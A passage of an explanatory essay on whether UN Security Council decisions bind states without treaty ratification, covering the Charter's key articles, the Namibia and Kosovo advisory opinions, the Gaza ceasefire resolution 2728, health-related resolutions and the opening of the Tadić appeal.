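# Can the UN Security Council Bind States Without Treaty Ratification?

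## The Charter, treaties and ratification

The UN Security Council, a body of fifteen governments responsible for international peace, can order states to do things, a power few international bodies have. Most international duties come from treaties, which a state accepts one at a time, often after a vote in its legislature. Duties imposed by the Council do not require this separate acceptance.

Suppose the Security Council adopts a resolution ordering every state to freeze the bank accounts of an armed group. Only the Council's fifteen members vote on it. A country with no seat on the Council may still have a legal duty to comply, even if its parliament never debated the text. That depends on what the country accepted when it joined the United Nations under the Charter, the 1945 treaty that created the organisation. It also depends on how the Council worded the resolution and whether it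 stayed within its powers. National law governs what then happens in the country's courts and ministries.

The question matters in practice when governments want a common rule sooner than a treaty could provide one. Limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time) are a recent candidate for such a rule.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The basic rule of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs other treaties, is that a treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it. States must also keep the treaties they have accepted. Acceptance usually takes several steps, and the Charter went through all of them in 1945.

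Delegates first negotiated the text in San Francisco from 25 April, working from the Dumbarton Oaks Proposals, a draft the great powers had prepared the year before. They proposed amendments and argued over them in committees. According to a chronology of the conference reproduced by Statehood Hawaii (2020), a plenary session unanimously approved the final text on 25 June. Delegates also had to show their "full powers", the papers proving that their governments had authorised them to sign.

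Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945. Signature fixes a treaty's text and shows that a government intends to ratify it, but under most modern treaties it does not yet oblige the state to carry out the terms. Before ratification, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory only not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

The next step is domestic approval, which international law mostly does not regulate. Article 110 of the Charter requires signatories to ratify "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes" and leaves each country to determine what those are.

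Ratification is the formal act by which a state tells other states that it consents to be bound by a treaty. In 1945 governments ratified the UN Charter by depositing a document with the United States. A parliament's vote to approve a treaty, though often called ratification, only allows the government to ratify, and the government can still decline.

The last step is entry into force, when the treaty starts to bind those that have ratified it. The drafters of each treaty choose the condition for this. The Charter required ratification by the five states with permanent Council seats and by a majority of the other signatories, and it entered into force on 24 October 1945. A demanding condition can delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 particular states, several of which have never ratified it.

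The gap between signing and ratifying treaties has long concerned the United Nations. According to a UN summary of the debate, when governments discussed a review of the organization's treaty-making before the General Assembly's thirty-fifth session, some hoped that making it easier to take part in drafting would lead to more ratifications.

National rules for approving a treaty differ a great deal. In the United States, the Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. The Treaty of Versailles, which contained the founding text of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, fell seven votes short in March 1920, when senators voted for it by 49 to 35. The United States never joined the League. With that defeat in living memory, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a delegate at San Francisco, said the day before the Charter was signed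 that he would try to get it through the Senate "with reasonable speed". The Senate consented in July 1945, by 89 votes to 2.

In the United Kingdom, the government can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a minister lays the treaty before Parliament, and the government may ratify it if neither House passes a resolution against it within 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons objects, the minister can give reasons for ratifying anyway, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons can then object again, and in principle it can do so indefinitely. If only the House of Lords objects, the government can still ratify once the minister has explained why.

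The British rule qualifies the example of the frozen bank accounts, because a state can take on a treaty duty without a parliamentary vote, and often does. A Council resolution differs in that the government need not have agreed to that particular rule either.

### The Council and its votes

The Council has five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, which includes every member state, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. The United Nations has 193 members, so 178 have no vote on the Council at any given time. Under Articles 31 and 32, a state without a seat may join the discussion when a matter specially affects its interests, and the Council must invite it if it is a party to the dispute, but it cannot vote in either case.

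In *From State Security to Human Security*, Sergeev and Lee mention two common explanations of why the five permanent members of the Security Council have their seats, which are their nuclear weapons and their victory in the Second World War. Only the second fits the dates, because delegates signed the Charter almost three weeks before the first nuclear test.

Article 27 sets the voting rules. Procedural decisions, such as what goes on the agenda, need nine votes. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which is the source of the veto. An amendment that came into force in August 1965 increased the Council from eleven members to fifteen and the threshold from seven votes to nine.

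Read literally, "concurring votes" would require all five permanent members to vote yes, but Council members have never applied the phrase so strictly. When the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain in April 1946, the Council treated the resolution as adopted. It treated later abstentions the same way, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice as settled in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can therefore abstain without blocking it. Even if all five abstained, a resolution would pass with the votes of nine of the ten elected members. Seven elected members can also defeat a resolution without a veto by withholding their votes, since only eight members would remain to vote for it.

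James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, compares the veto to baseball's three-strike rule, which is so familiar that people forget it could have been different. The conference papers support him at least in showing that delegations proposed other designs. The Philippines proposed that the Council decide by a majority of the permanent members and a majority of the elected members, voting separately. For the use of armed force, it wanted four fifths of the permanent members and three quarters of the elected members. Under either formula, no permanent member could have blocked a decision alone.

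The great powers kept the veto. *San Francisco Conference*, published in the American magazine *The Nation*, concluded that the large states had won most of the contests, and that the small states had got security when they had to choose between it and formal prestige. It also noted that whatever power the new organisation had to act lay with the Council.

### The Assembly, and the power it did not get

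Each member of the General Assembly has one vote, and important questions need two thirds of those present and voting. Articles 10 to 14 let the Assembly discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, study issues and make recommendations, but it mostly cannot bind states. Under Article 12, it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is dealing with unless the Council asks.

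The General Assembly can bind members on some matters. It approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, who then have to pay, and it makes rules for the organisation's internal running. The Charter also uses the word "decisions" for the Assembly's votes, which can mislead. The jurist Krzysztof Skubiszewski discussed this in a report on Assembly resolutions, published in the same volume as the Institut de Droit International's *The effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (1985). He pointed out that Article 18 is about how the Assembly votes, and that whether the result binds anyone depends on other articles. Members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions in one such article, but they made no matching promise about the Assembly.

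*Defining International Aggression* (United Nations Conference on International Organization, 1945) includes a Philippine amendment of 5 May 1945 that proposed giving the General Assembly "legislative authority to enact rules of international law". A rule passed by the Assembly would have bound every member once a majority of the Security Council approved it, or if the Council did not act within thirty days. The Assembly could also have codified existing international law and changed it in the process.

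This scheme had no ratification step. A government that was outvoted in the Assembly and held no seat on the Council could be bound by a new rule a month later.

Committee II/2 of the conference rejected the proposal, according to Skubiszewski, who cites volume 9 of the conference's published documents. The decision does not seem to have been close. *The Work of the International Law Commission* (2012), a handbook by UN staff first issued in 1966, describes the governments at San Francisco as "overwhelmingly opposed" to giving the United Nations power to enact binding rules of international law. The governments also rejected a milder proposal to let the Assembly impose certain general conventions on states by majority vote.

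The handbook's sentence covers the United Nations as a whole, while the proposal the committee rejected was about the Assembly. This difference hardly mattered in 1945, when few people imagined the Council writing general rules for the world, but it has mattered a good deal since.

Article 13 instead gave the Assembly a duty to start studies and make recommendations "encouraging the progressive development of international law and its codification". In 1947 the Assembly set up the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, to do that work. Some members of the committee that planned the Commission remarked that states would still have to conclude conventions before any of its output bound them, and this has proved true. The Commission's drafts became treaties such as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and each treaty binds the states that have joined it.

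Governments are more willing to support a principle in the General Assembly because its resolutions don't legally bind them. Skubiszewski quotes Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British judge on the International Court of Justice, as saying that many resolutions won their majorities "precisely because they were not binding in law". Skubiszewski held that states must expressly confer any real law-making power and that it cannot be read into the Charter by interpretation, so the Assembly could gain such a power only through a Charter amendment.

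### The articles that matter most

Five articles carry most of the weight in any argument about the Council's power to bind:

- **Article 24.** The members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and agree that it acts on their behalf.
- **Article 25.** The members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions in accordance with the Charter.
- **Article 39.** The Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and then recommends or decides what to do about it.
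- **Article 41.** The Council may decide on measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations, and may call on members to apply them.
- **Article 103.** When a member's duties under the Charter conflict with its duties under any other international agreement, the Charter duties prevail.

Articles 39 and 41 belong to Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and aggression. Lawyers call the Council's finding that one of these exists an "Article 39 determination", and they call the sanctions and similar measures it orders "Article 41 measures". Article 39 also distinguishes between recommending and deciding, which matters throughout this subject. Members may ignore a recommendation, but Article 25 requires them to carry out the parts of a resolution that are decisions.

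The Charter does require ratification in some cases. Article 43 provides for agreements under which members would put troops at the Council's disposal, and makes each of these "subject to ratification by the signatory states". No state has ever concluded one. Amendments to the Charter also need ratification, but under Article 108 an amendment comes into force for all members once two thirds of them, including the five permanent members, have ratified it. With 193 members, that means 129 ratifications, so an amendment could bind as many as 64 states that had not ratified it.

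Articles 25 and 41 do not require states to ratify individual Council decisions. A state that ratified the Charter in 1945, or joined later as South Sudan did in 2011, promised at that point to carry out the Council's decisions, including future ones.

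## How a Security Council resolution becomes binding

The promise in Article 25 covers only the Council's decisions, and much of a resolution's text is not a decision. A single resolution may condemn an attack, praise a mediator, encourage talks and impose an arms embargo, but only the embargo creates a duty for member states. Lawyers therefore ask more often whether a particular paragraph is binding than whether a whole resolution is.

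A resolution opens with a preamble, whose unnumbered paragraphs give the background and start with words such as "Recalling" or "Mindful of". Numbered operative paragraphs then set out what the Council wants done. Each begins with a verb, which is the best early clue to whether states must comply.

The Council's dealings with Libya in 1992 show the whole process. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, killing 270 people, the United States and the United Kingdom wanted Libya to hand over two suspects. In January, in resolution 731, the Council urged the Libyan government to give "a full and effective response" to their requests. Libya did not hand the men over. On 31 March the Council adopted resolution 748 under Chapter VII. This time it decided that Libya "must now comply", and that from 15 April all states "shall" refuse passage to nearly all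 flights to or from Libya.

In Article 25 of the UN Charter, members had agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. This was a decision, so each of them had a duty to turn the aircraft away. The duty applied equally to the ten Council members that voted in favour, the five that abstained, including China and India, and the UN members without a seat on the Council.

| Verb | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
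| Decides | Resolution 748 (1992): all states "shall" refuse passage to flights to or from Libya | Binds all members |
| Demands | Resolution 660 (1990): Iraq must withdraw from Kuwait "immediately and unconditionally" | Binds Iraq; the Council cited Articles 39 and 40 |
| Calls upon | Resolution 276 (1970): states should refrain from certain dealings with South Africa | Binds members, according to the International Court of Justice |
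| Urges | Resolution 731 (1992): Libya should respond fully to the requests for the suspects | Created no clear duty until resolution 748 |
| Emphasizes | Resolution 2728 (2024): the urgent need to expand aid to Gaza | Records a view |

"Decides" is the safest verb for a drafter who wants to bind states, but its effect depends on the words that follow. The Council ends many resolutions by deciding "to remain seized of the matter", which keeps the subject on its agenda and requires no action from states. Most of the legal argument is about whether "demands" and "calls upon" create obligations.

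### The Namibia test

The leading authority on those verbs concerns Namibia, then called South West Africa. South Africa had governed the territory since 1920 under a mandate from the League of Nations. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In resolution 276, of January 1970, the Council declared its presence illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings with the South African government that were inconsistent with that finding. The resolution did not cite Chapter VII. Later that year the Council asked the International Court of Justice what the legal consequences were for other states.

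In its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, usually known as the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice found no support in the Charter for the argument that Article 25 applies only to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Article 25 refers to "the decisions of the Security Council" without restriction. It appears next to Article 24, among the provisions on the Council's general functions, outside Chapter VII. Articles 48 and 49 already oblige members to carry out enforcement measures, so the narrow reading would make Article 25 redundant.

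There was also an argument that the Council had used the language of encouragement and had not meant to impose duties. The judges replied that nobody can tell without careful analysis, and that the answer depends in each case on four things:

- the terms of the resolution;
- the discussions leading to it;
- the Charter provisions the Council invoked;
- any other circumstances that help to establish its legal consequences.

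When the judges applied this test to resolution 276, they relied mostly on a line in the preamble to resolution 269, an earlier resolution on Namibia. There the Council had mentioned its responsibility to secure compliance with members' obligations under Article 25. From this they concluded that resolution 276's call to refrain from dealings with South Africa was a decision and bound all members.

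By 11 votes to 4, the Court held that members had to recognise that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal and avoid any dealings that implied otherwise. They could not make treaties with South Africa when it claimed to act for Namibia, or send it diplomatic missions whose remit included the territory. They could still accept its records of births, deaths and marriages there, since refusing those would only have hurt the inhabitants.

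An advisory opinion does not itself bind states, and the Namibia opinion did not end the argument. The Council agreed with the Court's conclusions in resolution 301 of October 1971, but France and the United Kingdom abstained. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because the same two words can create a duty in one resolution and only express a wish in another. A government may have to study the meeting records to know which was meant.

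### Reading a resolution after Kosovo

The Court returned to the subject when the General Assembly asked it whether Kosovo's February 2008 declaration of independence from Serbia was lawful. The answer depended partly on resolution 1244, which the Council had adopted in 1999 to put Kosovo under temporary UN administration. Because the Council had expressly acted under Chapter VII, the International Court of Justice (2010) had no doubt that the resolution "clearly imposes international legal obligations". It was harder to determine what those obligations were and whom they bound.

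The judges first considered how to interpret a resolution. The Vienna Convention's rules for interpreting treaties can provide guidance, but resolutions are made differently from treaties. States negotiate a treaty, and each then accepts it. The Security Council adopts a resolution by a vote, and the final text represents the view of the Council as a whole. A resolution can also bind states that had no part in writing it. A court may therefore need to look at what Council members said when they adopted the resolution, at other resolutions on the same issue, and at how UN bodies and the affected states behaved afterwards.

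The Court then compared the texts of several resolutions. In resolution 1203, of 1998, the Council had addressed demands to "the Kosovo Albanian leadership" by name. In resolution 1244 it did not name them, and it set no conditions for Kosovo's final status. Nineteen days later, in a resolution on Cyprus, the Council specified what a settlement there had to look like. The Court concluded that the Council spelled out such conditions when it wanted them, and had not done so for Kosovo. By ten votes to four, it held that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. The comparison suggests that a resolution meant to bind someone should name them and state exactly what they must do.

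Resolution 1244 also shows that a duty can last for years. The Council set up the international presence in Kosovo for 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". It never decided otherwise, so the resolution was still in force almost nine years later. Ending an open-ended resolution takes a new vote, which any permanent member can veto.

### Resolution 2728 and the Gaza ceasefire

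On 25 March 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2728 by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The ten elected members had written it after five vetoes defeated earlier texts on the war in Gaza. The Council demanded in the first paragraph a ceasefire for Ramadan, which had about two weeks left. It also demanded that all hostages be released unconditionally and that the parties respect international law in their treatment of detainees.

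Minutes after the vote, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called the text "this non-binding resolution", according to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2024). The White House spokesman John Kirby told reporters that there was "no impact at all on Israel", according to Common Dreams, an American news site. Other members objected at once. China's ambassador said that Council resolutions are binding, Slovenia's recalled their "binding nature", and Sierra Leone's said that the parties were obliged to respect the demand for a ceasefire.

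Like the United States, South Korea questioned whether the text was binding, although it was one of the ten states that drafted it. Its representative said that the text "may not be legally binding" because it lacked the word "decide" and did not invoke Chapter VII, according to the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, which argued the opposite. In a version of their joint statement quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the elected members said that all Security Council resolutions are binding. That goes too far, because Article 25 applies to decisions, and a paragraph in which the Council emphasises a need is hard to read as one.

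The State Department spokesman Matthew Miller gave a fuller explanation the next day. He said that the resolution imposed no "new obligations on the parties", unlike one that orders sanctions, but that it carried weight and should be implemented (Rev's transcript of the *Department of State Daily Press Briefing 3/26/24*, 2024). A reporter told him that this was a little contradictory. In a comment reproduced in Peace News' *The UN security council ceasefire resolution is binding on Israel*, Maya Ungar of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, described the American view as a narrower legal tradition in which a resolution binds only if the Council uses the word "decides" or invokes Chapter VII.

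Miller's point has some merit for part of the paragraph. International law already prohibited taking hostages and regulated the treatment of detainees, so a demand to obey those rules added little. But the laws of war, which limit how the parties may fight, did not require Israel or Hamas to stop fighting for Ramadan, so the ceasefire demand, if binding, imposed a new duty.

Under the Namibia test, the wording of resolution 2728 supports those who called it binding. Hannah Birkenkötter, a legal scholar, pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Why Today's UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire Is Legally Binding* (2024) that the Court had found a duty in "calls upon", and that "demands" is if anything stronger. She also argued that the absence of "decides" means little, because the Council cannot bring about a ceasefire simply by deciding on one. That is less convincing,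 because the Council can order the parties to stop. It did so in July 1948, when it ordered the governments fighting in Palestine to "desist from further military action" in resolution 54. The Council could have used such language in resolution 2728 but did not.

The case that resolution 2728 is binding is weakest on the Charter provisions invoked, because the Council cited none in particular. The resolution refers only generally to the Charter's purposes and principles, whereas the judges in the Namibia proceedings could at least point to an explicit mention of Article 25 in a related preamble. When Mozambique's ambassador introduced the draft, he called the war and its consequences "clear threats to international peace and security", but the text contains no such finding under Article 39. Under the Namibia opinion these gaps do not rule out a binding resolution, but they remove the easiest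 evidence that the Council was using its power to bind.

The discussions are mixed evidence on whether the resolution is binding. More members spoke for binding force than against it, but they did so after the vote, and the 1971 test refers to the discussions "leading to" a resolution. The Kosovo opinion is a little wider, since it lets a court consider statements made at the time of adoption. Before the vote, the Russian ambassador complained that the word "permanent" had been removed from the ceasefire paragraph at the last moment, and he proposed restoring it. The amendment failed, with three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. Delegates evidently thought that single words in this paragraph mattered, although political reasons could explain that as well as legal ones.

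The Kosovo opinion treats a resolution's final text as the view of the whole Council. This weighs against a reply an American lawyer might make, that the resolution passed only because the United States held back its veto, on the understanding that the text created no duty. If one abstaining member's private understanding could decide the matter, each permanent member would have a second veto that it could use after the vote.

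The remaining circumstances favour a duty to comply. Members described mass deaths and approaching famine, the ceasefire had a deadline about two weeks away, and several governments called for immediate implementation. A court applying the Namibia test would probably hold the ceasefire demand binding, but a careful lawyer could still advise otherwise. A sentence using "decides" and citing Chapter VII would have settled the question, though it might also have led to a fourth American veto.

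Hamas raises a separate problem, because it is not a UN member and never accepted Article 25. Birkenkötter relied on the Kosovo opinion, in which the judges noted that it was not uncommon for the Council to make demands on actors other than member states and intergovernmental organisations, such as the Kosovo Albanian leadership, and that a court must work out in each case whom the Council meant to bind. In her view, the demand to release the hostages must also have been aimed at Hamas. The judges did not explain why such a group would be bound without its consent, and they did not need to, since they found no relevant duty in resolution 1244.

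No ceasefire followed before Ramadan ended in April.

### Did states agree to all this in advance?

States are usually said to have consented in advance. Their promise in Article 25 covers future decisions, so the Council does not need new consent for each one. The Court took this approach in 1971, when it held that a decision binds members that voted against it and members without a seat on the Council. It said that holding otherwise would deprive the Council of its "essential functions and powers".

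The Charter is not the only treaty that relies on this kind of consent. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority of the parties can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical, and the change binds all of them without ratification. But this procedure applies only to chemicals already on the list, so the parties knew roughly what they were agreeing to. States that joined the Charter accepted binding decisions on the maintenance of international peace and security, with no comparable list to limit the subject.

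Critics of the argument accept that states agreed in 1945 to let the Council respond to particular crises, for example by cutting off trade with an aggressor, but do not accept that states agreed to let it write general rules for everyone. The San Francisco record supports them, since the governments there refused to give the United Nations a general law-making power. The end of Article 25 also supports them, because it says members carry out decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". In the Namibia opinion, the Court connected those words to the way the Council adopts its decisions, which suggests that members never promised to obey a decision outside the Charter.

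Two of the judges who dissented in 1971 worried about this. Gros (1971), in his *Dissenting opinion*, argued that an organisation's constitution fixes how much its members have agreed to do together, and that nobody can enlarge that by interpreting a purpose as broad as peace. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice wrote that the Council's job was "to keep the peace, not to change the world order". The majority read the Council's powers more broadly. They quoted a 1947 statement by the Secretary-General that members had given the Council powers "commensurate with its responsibility", limited only by the fundamental principles and purposes in Chapter I of the Charter.

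Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, denies that the Council has acquired a general power to legislate, even through resolutions 1373 and 1540, which imposed lasting duties on all states concerning terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. But he maintains that those resolutions are binding. He classes them as *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a lawful power for a purpose other than the one it was given for, rather than as ultra vires (beyond the Council's legal powers). For a government deciding whether to comply, this has much the same result as the argument from advance consent.

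That argument seems very strong for measures against a named country in a specific crisis, because Articles 39 and 41 describe such measures and every ratifying government could read those articles. It gets weaker as the rule becomes more general and less tied to a particular conflict. States can still accept a broad use of the power afterwards by complying with it, but their consent then rests more on that compliance than on ratification in 1945.

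### Article 103 and other treaties

A binding decision may require something that another treaty forbids, or forbid something that another treaty allows. Article 103 gives members' "obligations under the present Charter" priority over their obligations under "any other international agreement". It does not mention the Council, but Article 25 makes carrying out the Council's decisions a Charter obligation. That obligation therefore takes priority, whether a state concluded the other agreement before or after the resolution.

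Libya tested this in March 1992, before the Council imposed the flight ban. It sued the United States and the United Kingdom at the International Court of Justice under the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aircraft, which allows a state that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Libya said it had chosen to deal with the case itself and asked for an order protecting its right to do so. The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later the Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the requests.

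On 14 April the judges refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5, according to the International Court of Justice's press release on *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992). Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, quotes the core of the court's reasoning, which was that Article 25 required both states to carry out the Council's decisions, including resolution 748, and that these obligations "prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement, including the Montreal Convention". The resolution, then two weeks old, therefore overrode a right that Libya held under a treaty it had ratified.

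The order was provisional. The judges said only that the duty to comply applied *prima facie* (on a first look), and left open whether the resolution was valid and whether a court could review it. They never gave a final ruling on the point because Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999 and the parties later ended the case. The priority rule itself has had wide support since.

A treaty that conflicts with a Security Council measure stays in force under Article 103 of the UN Charter. States set it aside only as far as the conflict requires, according to a 2006 report by an International Law Commission study group led by the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi. When the Council lifts the measure, the treaty's duties apply again in full.

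Customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law, is less straightforward. Article 103 mentions only agreements, so read strictly it would leave customary rules untouched. Koskenniemi's group nevertheless sided with the prevailing opinion that Charter duties override custom too. One can reach the same result without Article 103, because states may agree among themselves to depart from most customary rules, and members agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The exception is rules of jus cogens, such as the ban on genocide, which no agreement can displace.

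Practice fits the wider reading. Under customary law, a ship on the high seas is generally subject only to the authority of the country whose flag it flies. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council adopted resolution 665, calling upon states with navies in the region to halt shipping and inspect cargoes, and their warships did so. Strictly speaking, the resolution permitted this but did not require it, and Article 103 refers only to obligations. The British House of Lords considered the same question in 2007, in the case of a man British forces were detaining in Iraq under a Council authorisation, and held that Article 103 covered the authorisation as well.

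## What counts as a threat to the peace, and what the Council may order

A Council decision overrides other treaties only if the Council had the power to make it. Under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It then chooses a response, which can be a recommendation, provisional measures such as a ceasefire (Article 40), measures short of armed force (Article 41), or armed force (Article 42).

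The Council must find a threat to the peace before it can order any enforcement measure, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice. The veto applies at both steps, so a permanent member can block the finding, or accept it and still block the measure.

The Charter defines none of the three terms in Article 39. At San Francisco, some delegations proposed listing the acts that would count as aggression. The committee on enforcement rejected the idea because warfare was changing too fast for any list to be complete, and an aggressor could exploit whatever it left out. A contributor to The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, sees a drawback to that flexibility, arguing that the power to define a threat is "inseparable from the interests of the five states holding a veto".

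The Council has relied on "threat to the peace" far more than on "breach of the peace" or "act of aggression". It has formally found a breach of the peace only a few times, including after the invasions of South Korea in 1950, the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Kuwait in 1990.

### How the threat to the peace widened

The Council was cautious at first. In 1946 one of its sub-committees considered whether General Franco's government in Spain, which had been friendly to the defeated Axis powers, endangered other countries. It concluded that the regime's activities "do not at present constitute an existing threat to the peace", and that the Council therefore could not order enforcement, according to *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of *The UN Security Council and International Law*. The Council first found a threat to the peace in 1948, during the war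 in Palestine. The table gives a selection of the Council's statements since then.

| Resolution | Situation | What the Council found | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (1948) | War in Palestine | "a threat to the peace within the meaning of Article 39" | Ordered a ceasefire |
| 418 (1977) | Apartheid South Africa | South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat | Banned arms sales to it |
| 748 (1992) | The Lockerbie bombing | Libya's failure to show that it had renounced terrorism was a threat | Banned flights and arms sales |
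| 794 (1992) | Civil war and famine in Somalia | "the magnitude of the human tragedy" was a threat | Authorised force to protect aid |
| 1368 (2001) | The attacks of 11 September | "any act of international terrorism" is a threat | Called for cooperation against terrorists |
| 2177 (2014) | Ebola in West Africa | The outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Encouraged and urged, but ordered nothing |
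| 2532 (2020) | COVID-19 | The pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace and security | Demanded ceasefires |

Civil war was the first large extension of what counts as a threat to the peace. In 1961 the Council expressed concern at the "danger of widespread civil war" in the Congo, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *Remembering Peace in a Time of War*. For a long time the Council tended to point to some effect across a border, such as refugees or foreign troops. In April 1991, for example, it responded to Iraq's repression of its Kurdish population by referring to the flow of refugees towards the frontiers. In the Somali case it pointed to no such effect and treated the suffering inside the country as enough.

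The Council also moved from identifying particular events as threats to identifying general kinds of danger. In January 1992, at its first meeting of heads of state and government, its president issued a note that described economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability, and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, as threats to peace and security. The note was not binding, but it showed what all fifteen members were then willing to call a threat. The Council's finding on Libya two months later still concerned one government's behaviour. By September 2001 the Council was calling every act of international terrorism a threat, whoever committed it and wherever it took place, and this general finding gave it a basis for imposing duties on every state.

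The Council's approach to weapons developed in a similar way. In the South African case, it had already found that a country's acquisition of arms could be a threat, although it tied that finding closely to the government's policies. The UN's guide now lists terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the illicit trade in small arms among the "potential or generic threats" that the Council has identified. These can count as threats even when no particular war is under way.

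### Ebola, COVID-19 and the limits of the label

The Council has moved furthest from military threats in its response to disease. In 2000 it said only that HIV/AIDS, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". In 2014 Ebola hit Guinea and its neighbours Liberia and Sierra Leone, both of which had come out of civil wars little more than ten years before. On 29 August the three countries' presidents wrote to the UN Secretary-General asking for a coordinated international response. More than 130 states sponsored the draft resolution (2014), which the Council adopted unanimously as resolution 2177 (2014) on 18 September.

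In the preamble, the Council reasoned that the outbreak could reverse the gains of peacebuilding and, unless contained, might lead to "civil unrest, social tensions and a deterioration of the political and security climate". It then determined that the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" was a threat to international peace and security. In the operative paragraphs, it called on states to lift travel restrictions and send medical help, urged them to follow the World Health Organization's recommendations, and decided only to remain seized of the matter.

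Scholars disagree about whether the Council's Ebola resolution made an Article 39 determination. Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council’s Mandate*, argues that it did not. Article 39 refers to a "threat to the peace", while the Council referred to a "threat to international peace and security", which she connects to its general responsibility under Article 24. She acknowledges that the Council has been inconsistent, since it used the longer phrase for Somalia and Rwanda and then took Chapter VII measures there. This is a serious problem for her reading, because if the Council could use the longer phrase and still authorise troops in Somalia, the phrase can hardly be what kept Ebola outside Article 39. The word "determining" also comes from Article 39. The simpler explanation is that the Council made an Article 39 determination and then chose to make recommendations,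 which the article allows.

The Council adopted a weaker text on COVID-19, although the outbreak was much larger. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and the Council took almost four months to respond. China and the United States were quarrelling over the name and origin of the virus and over the WHO's conduct, and the final text does not mention the WHO. All fifteen members voted in favour, in writing, according to the *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020).

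In resolution 2532, the Council did not determine that there was a threat to the peace. It acted "considering" that the pandemic was "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". This wording is almost identical to that of Article 33 of the Charter, which is in Chapter VI. That chapter deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes and mainly lets the Council make recommendations. The Council nonetheless demanded an immediate end to fighting in all situations on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It exempted operations against the Islamic State, Al-Qaida and other groups that it had listed as terrorist.

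Pavone (2021), in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, concludes that the ceasefire demand was only a recommendation. He relies partly on the verbs "demands" and "calls upon", which is doubtful, since the Council used "demands" to order Iraq out of Kuwait. His better evidence is that the Council did not find a threat to the peace. Without that finding, it had no clear basis for provisional measures under Article 40 or for sanctions against those who kept fighting. Pobjie thinks the demand could still bind under Article 24, by analogy with the Namibia opinion, but calls the position unclear. Both agree that the Council could not take enforcement measures under Articles 41 and 42.

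The veto applies to all Council votes except procedural ones, and permanent members have often vetoed recommendations, including many to admit new UN members. Pavone is therefore wrong to suggest that the United States could not have vetoed a mention of the World Health Organization on the ground that the veto does not apply to recommendations. Any of the five permanent members can insist on softer wording by threatening a veto.

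The Council has widened its list of threats to the peace, but not every global danger is on it. When Ebola returned to eastern Congo in 2018, the Council identified the armed conflict there as the threat and treated the disease as something the fighting made worse. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the security effects of climate change that twelve members supported. The NUS Centre for International Law observes that the Council tends to interpret Article 39 in terms of conflict, and the health resolutions fit that description. Members have agreed even less on new technology. Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, calls their work on it "limited, fragmented, and politically contested" in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026).

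### The Tadić decision

The fullest judicial discussion of Article 39 came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in The Hague. The Council set up the tribunal in May 1993 to try people accused of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. It did so by resolution, so no state ratified the tribunal's statute.

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslims and Croats in north-western Bosnia, was the first defendant to stand trial at the tribunal. His lawyers argued that states could create such a court only by concluding a treaty or amending the Charter, and that the Council, which has no judicial powers, could not give any to a tribunal. The trial judges declined to rule on whether the Council had acted lawfully. The appeal judges took up the question in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1995), reasoning that any court may check its own jurisdiction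 and that a court created unlawfully would have none.

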